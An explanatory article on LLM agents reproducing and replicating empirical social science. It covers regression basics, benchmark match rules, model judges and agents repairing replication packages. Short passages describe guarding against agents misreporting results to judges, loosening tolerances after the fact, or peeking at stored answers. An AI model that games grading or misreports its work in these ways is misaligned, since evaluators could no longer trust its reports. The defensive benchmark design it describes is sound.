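# Can LLM agents automate empirical social science, and what do replication benchmarks measure?

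## What it means to automate or replicate an empirical study

A replication benchmark in the social sciences tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can arrive at the results of a published study. Testers give the system some of the study's materials and compare the numbers or conclusions it returns with the published ones. The systems are agents, which are language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that work through a task in many steps by running code, reading files and reacting to the results. The studies are quantitative, meaning that researchers measure something about people, firms or governments and estimate a statistical relationship from the measurements.

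Checking published work by hand takes a lot of work. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) describes a project in which small teams rechecked 110 papers in economics and political science, spending an average of 13 working days per team. An agent that could do the same work would make such checks routine. Published studies are also useful for testing agents, because each has a result to compare with the agent's. But a researcher makes many decisions before getting a result, and a benchmark may leave only a few of them to the agent.

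### From a question to a data set

Suppose a political scientist wonders whether people vote less after their town loses its local newspaper. To make this a research question, she has to narrow it by choosing local or national elections, turnout or knowledge of the candidates, and one country or several. She settles on turnout in the municipal elections of one country.

Next, she chooses a design, which is a plan for answering her question with a comparison. She cannot close newspapers at random, so she can instead compare how turnout changed in towns whose only newspaper closed between the 2014 and 2018 elections and in towns that kept theirs. But newspapers may close in towns already in decline, where turnout would have fallen anyway. She plans to control for unemployment and income, which roughly means comparing towns that are alike in both.

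She then looks for data. The electoral commission publishes turnout, a trade directory lists newspapers by year, and the statistical office has unemployment and income. These files were collected for other purposes and do not match. Town names are spelled differently across files, two towns merged in 2016, and the commission changed its definition of a registered voter. Fixing these problems is called cleaning. She also has to turn the raw records into the quantities in the research question, which is called variable construction. Here, that means deciding what counts as a closure, including whether a daily newspaper closed if it became a weekly or moved its newsroom to the next city. Each decision becomes a line or two of code, and she may not mention it in the paper.

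Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and hard to spot later. The coding errors that Brodeur and colleagues' teams found included large-scale duplication of observations and a mislabeled main treatment variable. The second error is like marking towns that kept their newspaper as towns that lost it.

### Estimation and the regression table

With one row per town in a clean file, she can estimate the relationship. She uses a regression, which fits an equation of this form to the data:

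change in turnout = α + β × closed + γ × unemployment + δ × income + ε

Here "closed" is 1 for a town that lost its newspaper and 0 otherwise, α is the predicted change when all the other variables are zero, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The most common method, ordinary least squares, finds the values of α, β, γ and δ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted changes. She is interested in β. A specification is one complete set of choices about sample, variables, controls and estimation method, and each column of a results table usually reports one.

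Dependent variable: change in turnout, 2014 to 2018, in percentage points

| | (1) | (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper closed | −3.6*** (1.1) | −2.4** (1.0) |
| Unemployment rate (%) | | −0.30* (0.16) |
| Median income (thousands) | | 0.04 (0.05) |
| Number of towns | 412 | 398 |

Standard errors in parentheses. * p < 0.10, ** p < 0.05, *** p < 0.01. Constant not shown.

The −2.4 in column 2 is a coefficient. It means that, among towns with the same unemployment and income, the change in turnout was 2.4 percentage points lower where the newspaper closed. The 1.0 in parentheses is the standard error, which measures how precise the estimate is. *10 Things to Know About Reading a Regression Table*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists, gives a rule of thumb that in reasonably large samples a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.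 In column 2 that interval runs from −4.4 to −0.4, so the data are compatible with either a large drop or a very small one.

The stars indicate how small the p-value is. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this many standard errors from zero if the true coefficient were zero. Two stars mean a p-value below 5%, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant. They do not indicate whether the effect is large or whether the closure caused it.

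In the bottom row, column 2 has 14 fewer towns than column 1 because, in this example, the statistical office has no income figure for those 14. If someone rebuilding the table gets 401 towns, the difference suggests that they handled some records differently from the original researchers, even if the coefficients are close. Whoever builds the benchmark decides how close the coefficients must be to count as a match.

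### From estimates to a conclusion

She then runs robustness checks to see how much her estimate of −2.4 depends on choices she could reasonably have made differently. She reruns the regression without the largest cities, weights towns by population, adds a control for age, and counts newspapers that went weekly as closed. These checks matter because an analyst with enough freedom in the analysis can find an effect where none exists. The EGAP guide cites simulations by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in which a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate as high as 61% when the analyst could choose outcomes, controls and stopping points.

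The political scientist then has to interpret her results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separate this step from the choices about measurement, sample, specification, estimator, uncertainty and robustness checks. They call those choices the "design layer" and the step from the estimates to a claim about the hypothesis the "verdict layer". A rule for the verdict might be that four of six estimates must be negative and significant. If all six of her estimates are negative but only three are significant, her hypothesis fails under that rule. Without a rule fixed in advance, she could report the same estimates as supporting the hypothesis or as failing to support it.

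Last, she writes the paper and deposits a replication package with it. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) defines a replication package as the data, code and documentation that others need to regenerate the published results.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. To clean a file or run a regression, it needs software called a scaffold or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines this as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, coordinating tool calls and returning results. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode are examples.

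Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and describes the parts of a scaffold: a control loop, a set of tools, a way of tracking the state of the work, and a strategy for choosing what text the model receives at each step. Seven of the 13 rely mainly on a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning, requests an action, receives the result and starts again. In the newspaper study, the loop might run as follows. The model requests a list of the files, and the scaffold returns it. The model writes a script that joins turnout to closures. The scaffold runs the script and returns an error, because the 2018 file has no column named "town_id". The model opens the documentation, finds the column's new name, corrects the script and has the scaffold run it again. A long job produces more text than the model can take in at once, so many scaffolds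 shorten or drop the older part of the record.

Tool sets vary, but Rombaut found that every agent that gives the model any autonomy lets it read, search, edit and execute code. Writing about social science in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) says that an agent, unlike a plain chatbot, can read and write files, run R, Python or Stata, query databases, and carry its work over from the literature review to the analysis and the draft. Zhang's own example is an add-on for Claude Code with 26 "skills", which are packaged instructions and reference material for tasks from forming a hypothesis to answering reviewers.

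A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, as Anthropic points out. According to Rombaut, it also mixes in the effects of prompts, cost caps and step limits. Testers can partly separate these effects by holding one factor fixed. For example, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in three different scaffolds in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*.

### Four kinds of checking

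Suppose someone doubts the newspaper result. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) sorts the possible checks by the data they use. Checks on the original data concern reproducibility, and those on new data concern replicability. Kohler and colleagues adopt this scheme and divide reproducibility into three types, which makes four kinds of check in all.

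Re-execution means running the political scientist's own code on her own data to see whether it produces −2.4 again. Dreber and Johannesson call this computational reproducibility. It can fail because a file is missing, a software package has changed, or she updated the code after typing the table. A success shows that the code and data produce the published numbers, but not that the code is right. If she had labelled half the closures the wrong way round, re-execution would reproduce the wrong coefficient.

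In re-implementation, the checker writes new code from the paper's description and runs it on the original data. Dreber and Johannesson use the broader term recreate reproducibility, which also covers cases where the original data set is unavailable. Re-implementation is harder than rerunning the original code because the checker has to redo the variable construction and the estimation. A mismatch is also harder to interpret. The checker may have made a mistake, or the original code may have a bug that the new code does not repeat. The paper may also have left out how newspapers that went weekly were handled, so that the checker guessed differently. This last problem is underspecification, meaning that the paper omits a choice needed to obtain its numbers.

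A robustness check on the same data tests whether the result survives other defensible choices. The original author does some of this herself, but outsiders can do it more thoroughly. Dreber and Johannesson include checks ranging from a few alternatives to a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of plausible decisions. Three definitions of closure, four sets of controls, two samples and two estimation methods already make 48 specifications. Because there is no single correct output, somebody has to judge the spread of estimates.

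Replication on new data tests the same claim on data that the original study did not use. A direct replication keeps the design and analysis the same but might use the elections of 2018 and 2022, or the towns of a neighbouring country. A conceptual replication also changes the design, for example by interviewing residents before and after a closure. Neither should be expected to produce −2.4 again, because estimates vary across towns and years even when the claim is true. The checker therefore compares the direction, size and statistical significance of the effect instead.

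Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Brodeur and colleagues note that many economists and political scientists, including many of their own coauthors, use "replication" for checks on both old and new data. Xu and Yang point out that the term "replication package" preserves that older usage, although running such a package tests reproducibility. The Center for Open Science, in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), calls the situation "kind of a mess" and admits that it contributed by running "Reproducibility projects" that collected new data. The term "replication benchmark" is likewise used for tests of either kind.

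### What each task supplies

An agent's task depends both on the kind of check and on what the testers provide, which varies even among benchmarks of the same kind. *CORE-Bench* (2024), an early re-execution benchmark, has 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), the agent can see the code's outputs in the easiest version, while in the hardest it has little more than a README file and must install the software and run everything itself. In REPRO-Bench, which covers only social science, the agent must give a judgement instead of a number. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), it gets the paper, its package and a list of major findings, and must rate the paper's reproducibility on a four-level scale.

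Kohler and colleagues withhold much more in their re-implementation test. The agent never sees the paper, the original code or the results. It gets the data in the least processed form available, a description of the methods, extracted from the paper by another language model, and copies of the results tables with every number blank. This still gives the agent a lot of help. The blank tables keep their row and column labels, and the description includes the filters for each table and the regression formula where the paper gives them. For the newspaper study, the agent would be told that column 2 controls for unemployment and income, so it would not have to choose those controls itself.

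*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests replication with new data. The agent receives a paper and one focal claim chosen by experts. It extracts the details of the original study and searches the web for suitable data. The later stages use data prepared for the benchmark, regardless of what the agent finds, so a failed search does not affect them. The agent then writes a plan, runs the analysis (with existing code in an easy setting and without it in a hard one), and concludes whether the claim meets a criterion that human replicators fixed in advance.

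The table sets these tasks beside a new study, where the researcher starts from a topic. It gives the typical case for each.

| Task | What the agent receives | What the agent must do | What people have already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Paper, original data, authors' code | Set up the software, run and repair the code, find the relevant output | Every step of the study, from question to writing |
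| Re-implementation | Description of methods, original data, often blank tables | Clean the data, construct variables, write and run the estimation | Question, design, data search, main specification, interpretation |
| Robustness checks on the same data | Paper, original data, usually code | Choose plausible alternatives, run them, judge the spread | Question, design, data search, main specification |
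| Replication on new data | Paper and a chosen claim; new data, unless the agent must find them | Plan and run the analysis, apply the criterion, sometimes search for data | Question, original design, choice of claim, criterion for success |
| New study | A topic | All steps | Earlier research on the topic |

A good score is direct evidence of how well an agent performs the steps in the third column under that benchmark's conditions. The newspaper study could also have gone wrong at any step in the fourth column, by asking a question with no clear answer, comparing towns that weren't comparable, or drawing a stronger conclusion than the estimates allow. Does skill at the steps an agent performs carry over to the steps that people performed for it?

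## How a benchmark decides that a result matches

An agent that rebuilds the newspaper study might return −2.3 where the political scientist published −2.4. Whether that counts as a success depends on the benchmark's match rule, its criterion for deciding whether a number agrees with the published one. These rules differ so much that the same outputs can score below 1% under one and above 90% under another.

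### Comparing two numbers

Write *b* for the published coefficient, *s* for its standard error and *b′* for the coefficient the agent obtained.

The strictest rule in common use is equality after rounding. Xu and Yang rerun authors' code, round each coefficient it produces to the number of decimals printed in the paper, and require it to equal the published one. They pair produced and published coefficients one to one, so a single output cannot match two published numbers. They leave out standard errors because papers report them inconsistently and some depend on the random seed of a bootstrap (a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data). They argue for exact matching on the grounds that a coefficient agrees to the last digit only if the controls, the sample and the data transformations are all right. This argument is more convincing for coefficients printed with more digits,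 since one printed as 0.01 matches anything from about 0.005 to 0.015.

At the other extreme, a benchmark can check only whether *b* and *b′* have the same sign. Nguyen and colleagues require the new estimate to show the same pattern as the original and also to be significant at the 5% level.

Kohler and colleagues use two measures of distance that fall between these extremes. The first counts a match when

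|*b′* − *b*| / *s* ≤ 1.96

This amounts to asking whether the agent's coefficient lies inside the published 95% confidence interval. The second measure is the percentage difference, 100 × |*b′* − *b*| / |*b*|, which they turn into a letter grade:

| Grade | Difference from the published value |
|---|---|
| A | under 2% |
| B | 2% to under 20% |
| C | 20% to under 40% |
| D | 40% to under 60% |
| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign |
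| F | no value produced |

Percentage differences become unstable when the published value is close to zero. If that value is smaller than 0.001 in absolute size, graders use the absolute difference instead and give an A for anything under 0.002. An agent that returns 0.0020 for a published 0.0005 gets an A, although its number is four times the published one. Graders may also rescale the agent's value when the two numbers differ by roughly a power of ten, which usually means the units differ.

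Three invented cases show how far these rules can diverge.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published coefficient (standard error) | 0.120 (0.040) | 0.120 (0.040) | 2.000 (0.010) |
| Obtained coefficient | 0.126 | 0.045 | 2.030 |
| Equal after rounding? | No | No | No |
| Same sign? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance in published standard errors | 0.15 | 1.875 | 3 |
| Within 1.96 standard errors? | Yes | Yes | No |
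| Percentage difference | 5% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Grade | B | E | A |

The 0.126 is very close to the published value and fails only a test of exact equality. The 0.045 is inside the published interval but well under half the published effect. If its standard error is also 0.040, it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero and no longer significant, so the coefficient "matches" without reproducing the paper's finding. Few readers would care about the difference between 2.030 and 2.000, but the original estimate is so precise that they are three standard errors apart.

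The two distance measures are linked by the published t-statistic, |*b*|/*s*, which is the number of standard errors between the coefficient and zero:

distance in standard errors = proportional difference × |*b*|/*s*

In the third case the t-statistic is 200, so a 1% difference equals two standard errors. When the t-statistic is 2, just above the usual threshold for significance, any value from 2% to 198% of the published one is within 1.96 standard errors. If the published coefficient is not significant, zero and some values with the wrong sign also count as matches.

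A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but an agent working on the original data has the same sample. With the same specification, it should get the same number. The 1.96 rule therefore only compares a difference between the two estimates with the paper's reported uncertainty, and doesn't test whether chance explains that difference.

Alizadeh and colleagues scored real agent outputs under several rules. Their agents tried to recover 72 coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy, which reports them as odds ratios (a form of coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes). Given the model specification but not the code, Claude Code matched the significance stars, odds ratio and z-score (the distance from zero in standard errors) together in fewer than 1% of cells, and the odds ratio alone in up to 17.2%. Codex matched all three in 39.4%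 of cells and the odds ratio in 58.1%. It was far ahead on exact numbers, but both agents did well on qualitative findings, matching the sign and significance in more than 91% of cells.

### From single numbers to whole papers

A paper has many coefficients, so the benchmark has to combine their grades. Kohler and colleagues convert the grades to points (A = 5, down to F = 0), average them within each table, average the tables within each paper, and convert the result back to a letter. Averaging can hide different kinds of error. A table gets a C if half its numbers are nearly perfect and half have the wrong sign, but also if every number is off by 30%.

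The alternative is all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a paper as reproduced only if every result in it is right. If an agent gets each result right with probability *p*, and the paper's *k* results are independent, it gets the whole paper right with probability *p* to the power *k*, which falls quickly as *k* grows. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' sample average 107 coefficients. An agent that got each coefficient right 99% of the time would get all 107 right in only 34% of attempts.

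Results are rarely independent, though. The benchmark in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* has 221 tasks from 54 papers, or about four per paper. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and 78.0% of the papers entirely right, close to the 76% that the formula gives for four independent tasks. Codex got 62.1% of the tasks right and 35.8% of the papers entirely right, well above the 15% that the formula gives. Part of this difference arises because some papers have more tasks than others, which raises the average. But Codex's errors also seem to have been clustered. It produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, and when a package will not run, all the tasks from that paper tend to fail. All-or-nothing scoring also widened the gap between the agents from 31 to 42 percentage points.

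Xu and Yang use a less strict rule with four grades. A paper is fully reproducible if all the coefficients in its main regression tables match, largely reproducible if more than 80% match, partially reproducible if 50% to 80% match, and otherwise not reproducible. In one of their examples, Rueda's (2017) study of vote buying in Colombia, 31 of 35 coefficients matched. The other four depend on survey data that the author could not share publicly. The study would fail a strict rule, even though every coefficient that anyone could check matched exactly.

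### Blanks and guesses

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat missing answers. Kohler and colleagues exclude missing cells from their headline grades. Suppose an agent fills in six of a table's ten cells, all within 2%, and leaves four blank. The average over the six is 5 points, an A. With the blanks counted as zeros, the average is 3 points, a C. A zero is unfair to the agent if the package lacks the data, but excluding blanks rewards an agent for skipping hard cells. In Kohler and colleagues' experiment, the agents filled between 66% and 90% of cells, and counting the blanks as zeros changes which agent ranks first at the paper level.

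The reproduction rate for whole papers also depends on which papers are counted. Xu and Yang fully reproduced 237 papers, which is 94% of the 251 with accessible data and runnable code but 62% of all 384 they sampled. The first figure is more informative about their system and the second about the literature. The treatment of inconclusive verdicts also affects the rate, and Nguyen and colleagues count them as wrong.

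A score also needs to be compared with the score from guessing. In Kohler and colleagues' sample, always answering "positive" would give 68% sign agreement, so their agents' 75% to 91% is less impressive than it would be against the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Guessing was a bigger problem in an earlier benchmark, *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which agents built on GPT-4o rated the reproducibility of 112 papers from 1 to 4. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time, but because 48 of the papers have a true rating of 4, an agent that always answered "4" would be correct 43% of the time. The best existing agent, CORE-Agent, had an accuracy of 21.4%, and the team's improved version reached 36.6%, still lower than always answering "4".

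One of the team's improvements was to tell the agent to write down a dummy score at the start and refine it later. CORE-Agent had given a valid rating for only 46.4% of the papers, with the rest marked wrong, while the improved version gave one for 92.9%. The headline score rose because the improved version gave more valid ratings. Among valid ratings, accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, possibly because the added papers were harder.

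### Formulas and model judges

All the numerical rules always give the same output the same score, but the numbers being compared can contain errors. Kohler and colleagues had a language model read the published tables from page images. When they checked 24 tables by hand, they found no errors in upright tables and occasional ones in the second or third decimal of sideways or multi-page tables. An error that small hardly affects a letter grade, but it can make a correct answer fail a rule that requires exact equality. They also looked informally at coefficients that were far from the originals and traced most of them to mismatched units that their comparison had missed, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data.

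Sometimes the published result is wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues found a coefficient printed with two significance stars, although its z-score meets the threshold for only one under the paper's legend. Even an agent that runs the original code therefore gets a mismatch in that table cell.

An agent's results can vary between runs even when the scoring formula is repeatable. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents several times on the same papers, 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 published standard errors between runs. A small gap between two agents after one run each is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

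A formula can't grade a replication plan or a written conclusion, so developers usually give a language model a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. Nguyen and colleagues have GPT-4o compare each of 13 parts of an agent's interpretation with the human replicators' report, score the match from 0 to 3, and average the scores. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses machine-learning and AI-for-science papers. One model writes a rubric for each task, and another inspects the agent's code, log and figure before scoring five criteria, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes.

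Judges that rely on an agent's own report can be misled by it. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark covering several disciplines, the evaluator deletes the agent's outputs, reruns the submitted code in a clean environment without network access, and gives credit only for what the rerun produces.

Nguyen and colleagues, Falck and colleagues, and *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, measured how well such judges agree with people. Each statistic in the table equals 1 for perfect agreement, but the statistics differ, so the rows aren't comparable.

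| | What was judged | Humans with each other | Model with humans | Model with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 128 checkpoints in social-science replications | 0.591 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.659 for GPT-4o, 0.525 for GPT-5 (Pearson) | 0.403, GPT-4o with GPT-5 (Pearson) |
| Falck and colleagues | Rankings of replicated figures | 0.30 (Kendall's tau) | 0.19 (Kendall's tau) | 0.66, same judge run twice (Kendall's tau) |
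| *FinResearchBench II* | Sample of 4,052 rubric items on financial reports | 0.622 (kappa) | 0.694 (kappa) | not given here |

Falck and colleagues chose the tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so their figures are probably worse than typical. Even so, their judge's scores matched each other across runs far more closely than they matched the human experts' scores. They found that averaging several runs of a judge reduces the random noise in its scores, but averaging cannot remove a bias that every run shares.

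Model judges seem more trustworthy when the question is small. The most favourable result comes from the financial reports, where the judges only had to label small, separate rubric items and agreed with experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. Nguyen and colleagues' judge compared extracted facts about a study with a reference, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

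Changing the model that judges the agents' work can change their ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, the agent built on OpenAI's o3 ranked first on interpretation, with 94.5 out of 100, when GPT-4o was the judge. When GPT-5 judged the same work, the score fell to 72.1 and the agent ranked third, while the agent built on GPT-5 ranked first.

Combining a model judge with all-or-nothing scoring makes the problem worse. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, requires every relevant rubric item to pass, so one item rated differently on a rerun can reverse the verdict. If a judge rated each item correctly 95% of the time, independently, a submission that deserved to pass all ten items would pass only about 60% of the time. The benchmark's developers had each of two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times to measure how often verdicts reversed.

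### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Exact equality suits re-execution, where any difference from the published digits is worth explaining. Where the analysis involves random draws, some tolerance is reasonable.

Exact equality is too strict a test for re-implementation. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents often missed the published digits because the paper did not explain how certain survey codes were handled, rather than because they analyzed the data badly. Percentage difference and distance in standard errors are better measures, but benchmarks need to report both, along with sign and significance. The standard-error rule is lenient when estimates are imprecise, as with the 0.045, and the percentage rule ignores precision.

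Fixing the tolerance before seeing the result also helps. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a system in which the agent must record the measure, units and tolerance for each number before it judges its output. This stops the agent from loosening the standard afterwards, although it still sets its own tolerance when the paper being replicated doesn't state one.

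With new data, direction and significance are more sensible criteria than matching digits, although a real effect can fail to reach significance in a small new sample. Requiring the new estimate to fall within 1.96 original standard errors of the original estimate is too strict, because the new estimate also has sampling error. If both studies are equally precise and the true effect is identical, only about 83% of new estimates will fall inside the original 95% interval. A fairer comparison divides the difference between the estimates by √(*s*² + *s′*²), where *s* and *s′* are the original and new standard errors.

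All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for a journal that wants to certify papers before publication, because one wrong table is enough to delay a paper. The share of correct results is more informative about an agent's skill, when reported with blank answers and the score expected from guessing. Model judges are useful for grading plans and written conclusions, if people regrade a sample.

None of these rules can reward an agent for improving on the original study. *Scientist World* (2026), which builds tasks from published papers, therefore forbids scoring by closeness to the published number. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.87, an agent that reaches 0.95 must score higher than one that reaches 0.87. This works for measures like accuracy, where everyone agrees that higher is better. But an estimate of a larger fall in turnout would not be better than an estimate of −2.4, so a social-science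 benchmark that stopped scoring against the published number would need another way to tell good analysis from bad.

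## Running the authors' own code

An agent that reruns a published study's existing code has no analytical choices to make. The task would be trivial if every replication package ran as deposited, but *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) cites an audit in which about 74% of shared scripts in R, a free statistical language, would not run in a clean environment, meaning on a computer with nothing left over from the original project.

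### Why deposited code fails

The political scientist ran her scripts on her own laptop, and they probably depend on details of its setup that she never wrote down. Her first script might load a file from "C:/Users/" followed by her name, a folder that no other computer has. The fix takes seconds once someone knows where the file is, but agents have often had trouble with it. Hu and colleagues looked at papers that people had fully reproduced but agents had rated irreproducible. The most common cause of the disagreement was a file in an unexpected place. In one package, two data files were in a different folder from the script, and two agents concluded, without searching, that the data were missing.

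Scripts also rely on libraries, collections of functions that users install separately. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* lists among the failures a script that uses functions from dplyr, a popular R library, without loading it. Such a script works if its author loaded the library by hand earlier in the session, but fails in a new session. Other scripts run only inside RStudio, an editor for R code. Version 2 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, removed a command for appending rows, so older scripts that use it now stop with an error. Many social scientists work in Stata, a commercial program that the agent's computer may not have.

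A package may contain a dozen scripts and no note saying what order to run them in. *PaperRepro* gives the example of a script that creates a data file called appendedfinal.dta and another that loads it to draw a figure. If the second script runs first, it either stops or produces a wrong figure. The agent has to infer the order from the files each script reads and writes. Even a successful run can leave nothing to compare, because some scripts only display a figure on screen. The agent then has to add a line that saves it.

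Most of these faults produce an error message, but some don't. Xu and Yang describe a pattern in Stata code that deletes a variable and then rebuilds it from a formula. If the formula fails, the script may continue without the variable. They write that many of the failures they encountered were silent, and that they found these only by comparing the outputs of different stages.

An agent cannot recover missing data by repairing the code, so the best it can do is report that the file is missing.

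### Early scores and what changed

CORE-Bench took its papers from Code Ocean, a platform where authors deposit code with a working software environment. Its developers checked by hand that each paper's results could be reproduced, and kept only those whose code ran in under 45 minutes. At the hardest level, they withheld the environment and asked the agent questions about the code's output. In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o in the CORE-Agent scaffold, answered 19% of these tasks correctly.

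REPRO-Bench used messier material. Of its 112 papers, 92 came from Brodeur and colleagues' project. The average package held 142 files and 4.2 gigabytes, and 63 of the packages used only Stata. The agent rated each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4, and its rating had to match the one that Hu and colleagues derived from a published reproduction report. A 4 meant the major findings reproduced fully, a 3 meant there were small reporting slips such as rounding errors, a 2 meant the code had minor errors that left the findings intact, and a 1 meant the findings did not reproduce. In the best early result, 36.6% of the agent's ratings matched.

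*PaperRepro* raised this to 44.6% with the same model family, GPT-4o, by giving setup, execution and scoring to separate agents. That is only slightly above the 43% for always answering "4". After its developers found and corrected 13 faulty tasks in the benchmark, the system scored 50.9%, against 46% for always answering "4". It got 75% right on the 28 packages that were easiest to run and 33% on the 48 hardest. When it wrongly declared a paper irreproducible, the error usually began with a failed installation or with running the code in the wrong order.

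Agents built on later models have done far better on CORE-Bench. Its developers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, which rose to 95% after they corrected the grading. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then built a cleaned-up version with 39 tasks, ten of them from social science. The newer Opus 4.6 got all 39 right in CORE-Agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex missed only one in Codex CLI. Each task counts for 2.6 percentage points, so small differences near the top mean little.

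The scaffold made a large difference here too, though no scaffold was best for every model. GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and did better in CORE-Agent.

### How agents repair code

To measure what a scaffold adds, Shah and colleagues took five R studies whose results they could reproduce and made 130 copies with deliberate faults. A repair counted only if the script ran and its output matched the original.

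In one arrangement, a model received the broken script and its error log and had up to five attempts to return a corrected script. The fullest prompt also contained the paper's text, the supporting scripts and detailed instructions. In the other arrangement, the model worked inside a scaffold for up to 20 minutes and could open and edit files and rerun the analysis as it went. The table compares the two arrangements for the same model, Qwen3-Coder.

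| Planted faults | Full prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: wrong paths, missing libraries, typos | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate: outdated libraries, missing variables, several syntax errors | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural: missing functions or blocks of analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The scaffolds helped most with the simple faults. An agent can list the folder to find the name of a missing file, which a model that sees only a script and an error message has to guess. Repairing structural faults depends more on understanding the study. GPT-4o, which Shah and colleagues tested only with prompts, repaired 42.9% of them with just the script and the log, and 71.4% with the fullest prompt. Restoring a missing block of analysis is close to re-implementation, because the model has to write code that does what the paper describes.

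The agents' advantage in this comparison may come partly from having more attempts, because they could rerun code as often as the 20 minutes allowed. The correct outputs were also stored where the agents could have opened them, but Shah and colleagues read the logs and found that no agent did so before finishing its repair.

Nadgir and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with code that won't run. When an agent found the cause and changed only that, it got the right answer 95.2% of the time. When it abandoned the original code and wrote its own, it got the right answer 67.8% of the time. The gap was almost the same, 96% against 68%, on the 26 tasks where some agents fixed the code and others rewrote it, which suggests that it isn't mainly due to agents rewriting the hardest packages.

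In one of their cases, a study of how people share political news, the code required a library called bsts, which was hard to install. Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent found a good fix. It noticed that the figure in question didn't need bsts, disabled the lines that loaded unavailable libraries, and ran the rest. Opus 4.6 in OpenCode tried to build one of the components that bsts requires and ran out of time. In a different task, on drug sensitivity, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could not install a library, so it rewrote the analysis with different data preparation and got a wrong number.

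Agents also save people time. In a trial by Nadgir and colleagues, five team members each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers in machine learning and social science, using Codex for five papers and no AI for the other five. Sessions without AI lasted about 2.1 times as long as those with Codex, and five of the 25 reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 Codex sessions, the agent needed no help after a person had started it. The trial did not measure accuracy because the team had no verified answers to check against.

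An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its results need rechecking. In repeated runs of Codex with five models, the agents solved 93% of tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%. They reported lower confidence when more of their commands produced errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

### Reproducing three journals' papers

Xu and Yang designed a workflow that can process hundreds of papers. Claude decides which program to run next, interprets error messages and chooses among stored fixes. Ordinary programs, which always give the same output for the same input, handle the files and all the statistics. Each stage has a text file that describes its inputs and outputs and lists past failures with their fixes. If Claude encounters a new kind of failure, it proposes a fix, which a person reviews before it is added to the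 list.

A paper goes through the workflow as follows.

1. A program finds the link to the replication package in the paper's PDF and downloads the files.
2. Another program prepares the code by replacing fixed paths, handling outdated commands and switching off graphics windows.
3. The workflow runs all the scripts and logs every regression, including its coefficients, standard errors and sample size.
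4. A language model that can read images extracts every coefficient from the published regression tables.
5. A matching program pairs the logged coefficients with the published ones under the exact-match rule.
6. If 80% or fewer of the coefficients match, the workflow makes up to three rounds of repairs before it gives a final verdict.

Logging everything saves having to work out in advance which line of code produced which column, but it creates some risk of accidental matches. Suppose a log holds 500 unrelated coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. The chance that at least one rounds to 0.12 is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With three decimals, the chance falls to 22%. Pairing numbers one-to-one reduces the risk, as does matching tables to commands in addition to matching individual numbers. An entire paper is much less likely to match by accident than a single coefficient.

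Their worked example is Rueda's study of whether vote buying in Colombia is more common where polling stations are small. Its package has 25 Stata scripts. Of the 35 coefficients, 31 matched, including all 27 in three of the five regression tables. The other four, all three in a fourth table and one of the five in the last, did not match because the package lacks a restricted survey file. The whole process, including some further statistical tests, took less than four minutes.

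For the main study, Xu and Yang sampled eight quantitative papers per year from each of three leading political science journals, covering 2010 to 2025.

| Stage | Papers left | Why papers dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 384 | |
| Files in a public repository | 275 | 109 had no replication package |
| Accessible data and executable code | 251 | 24 had restricted or proprietary data |
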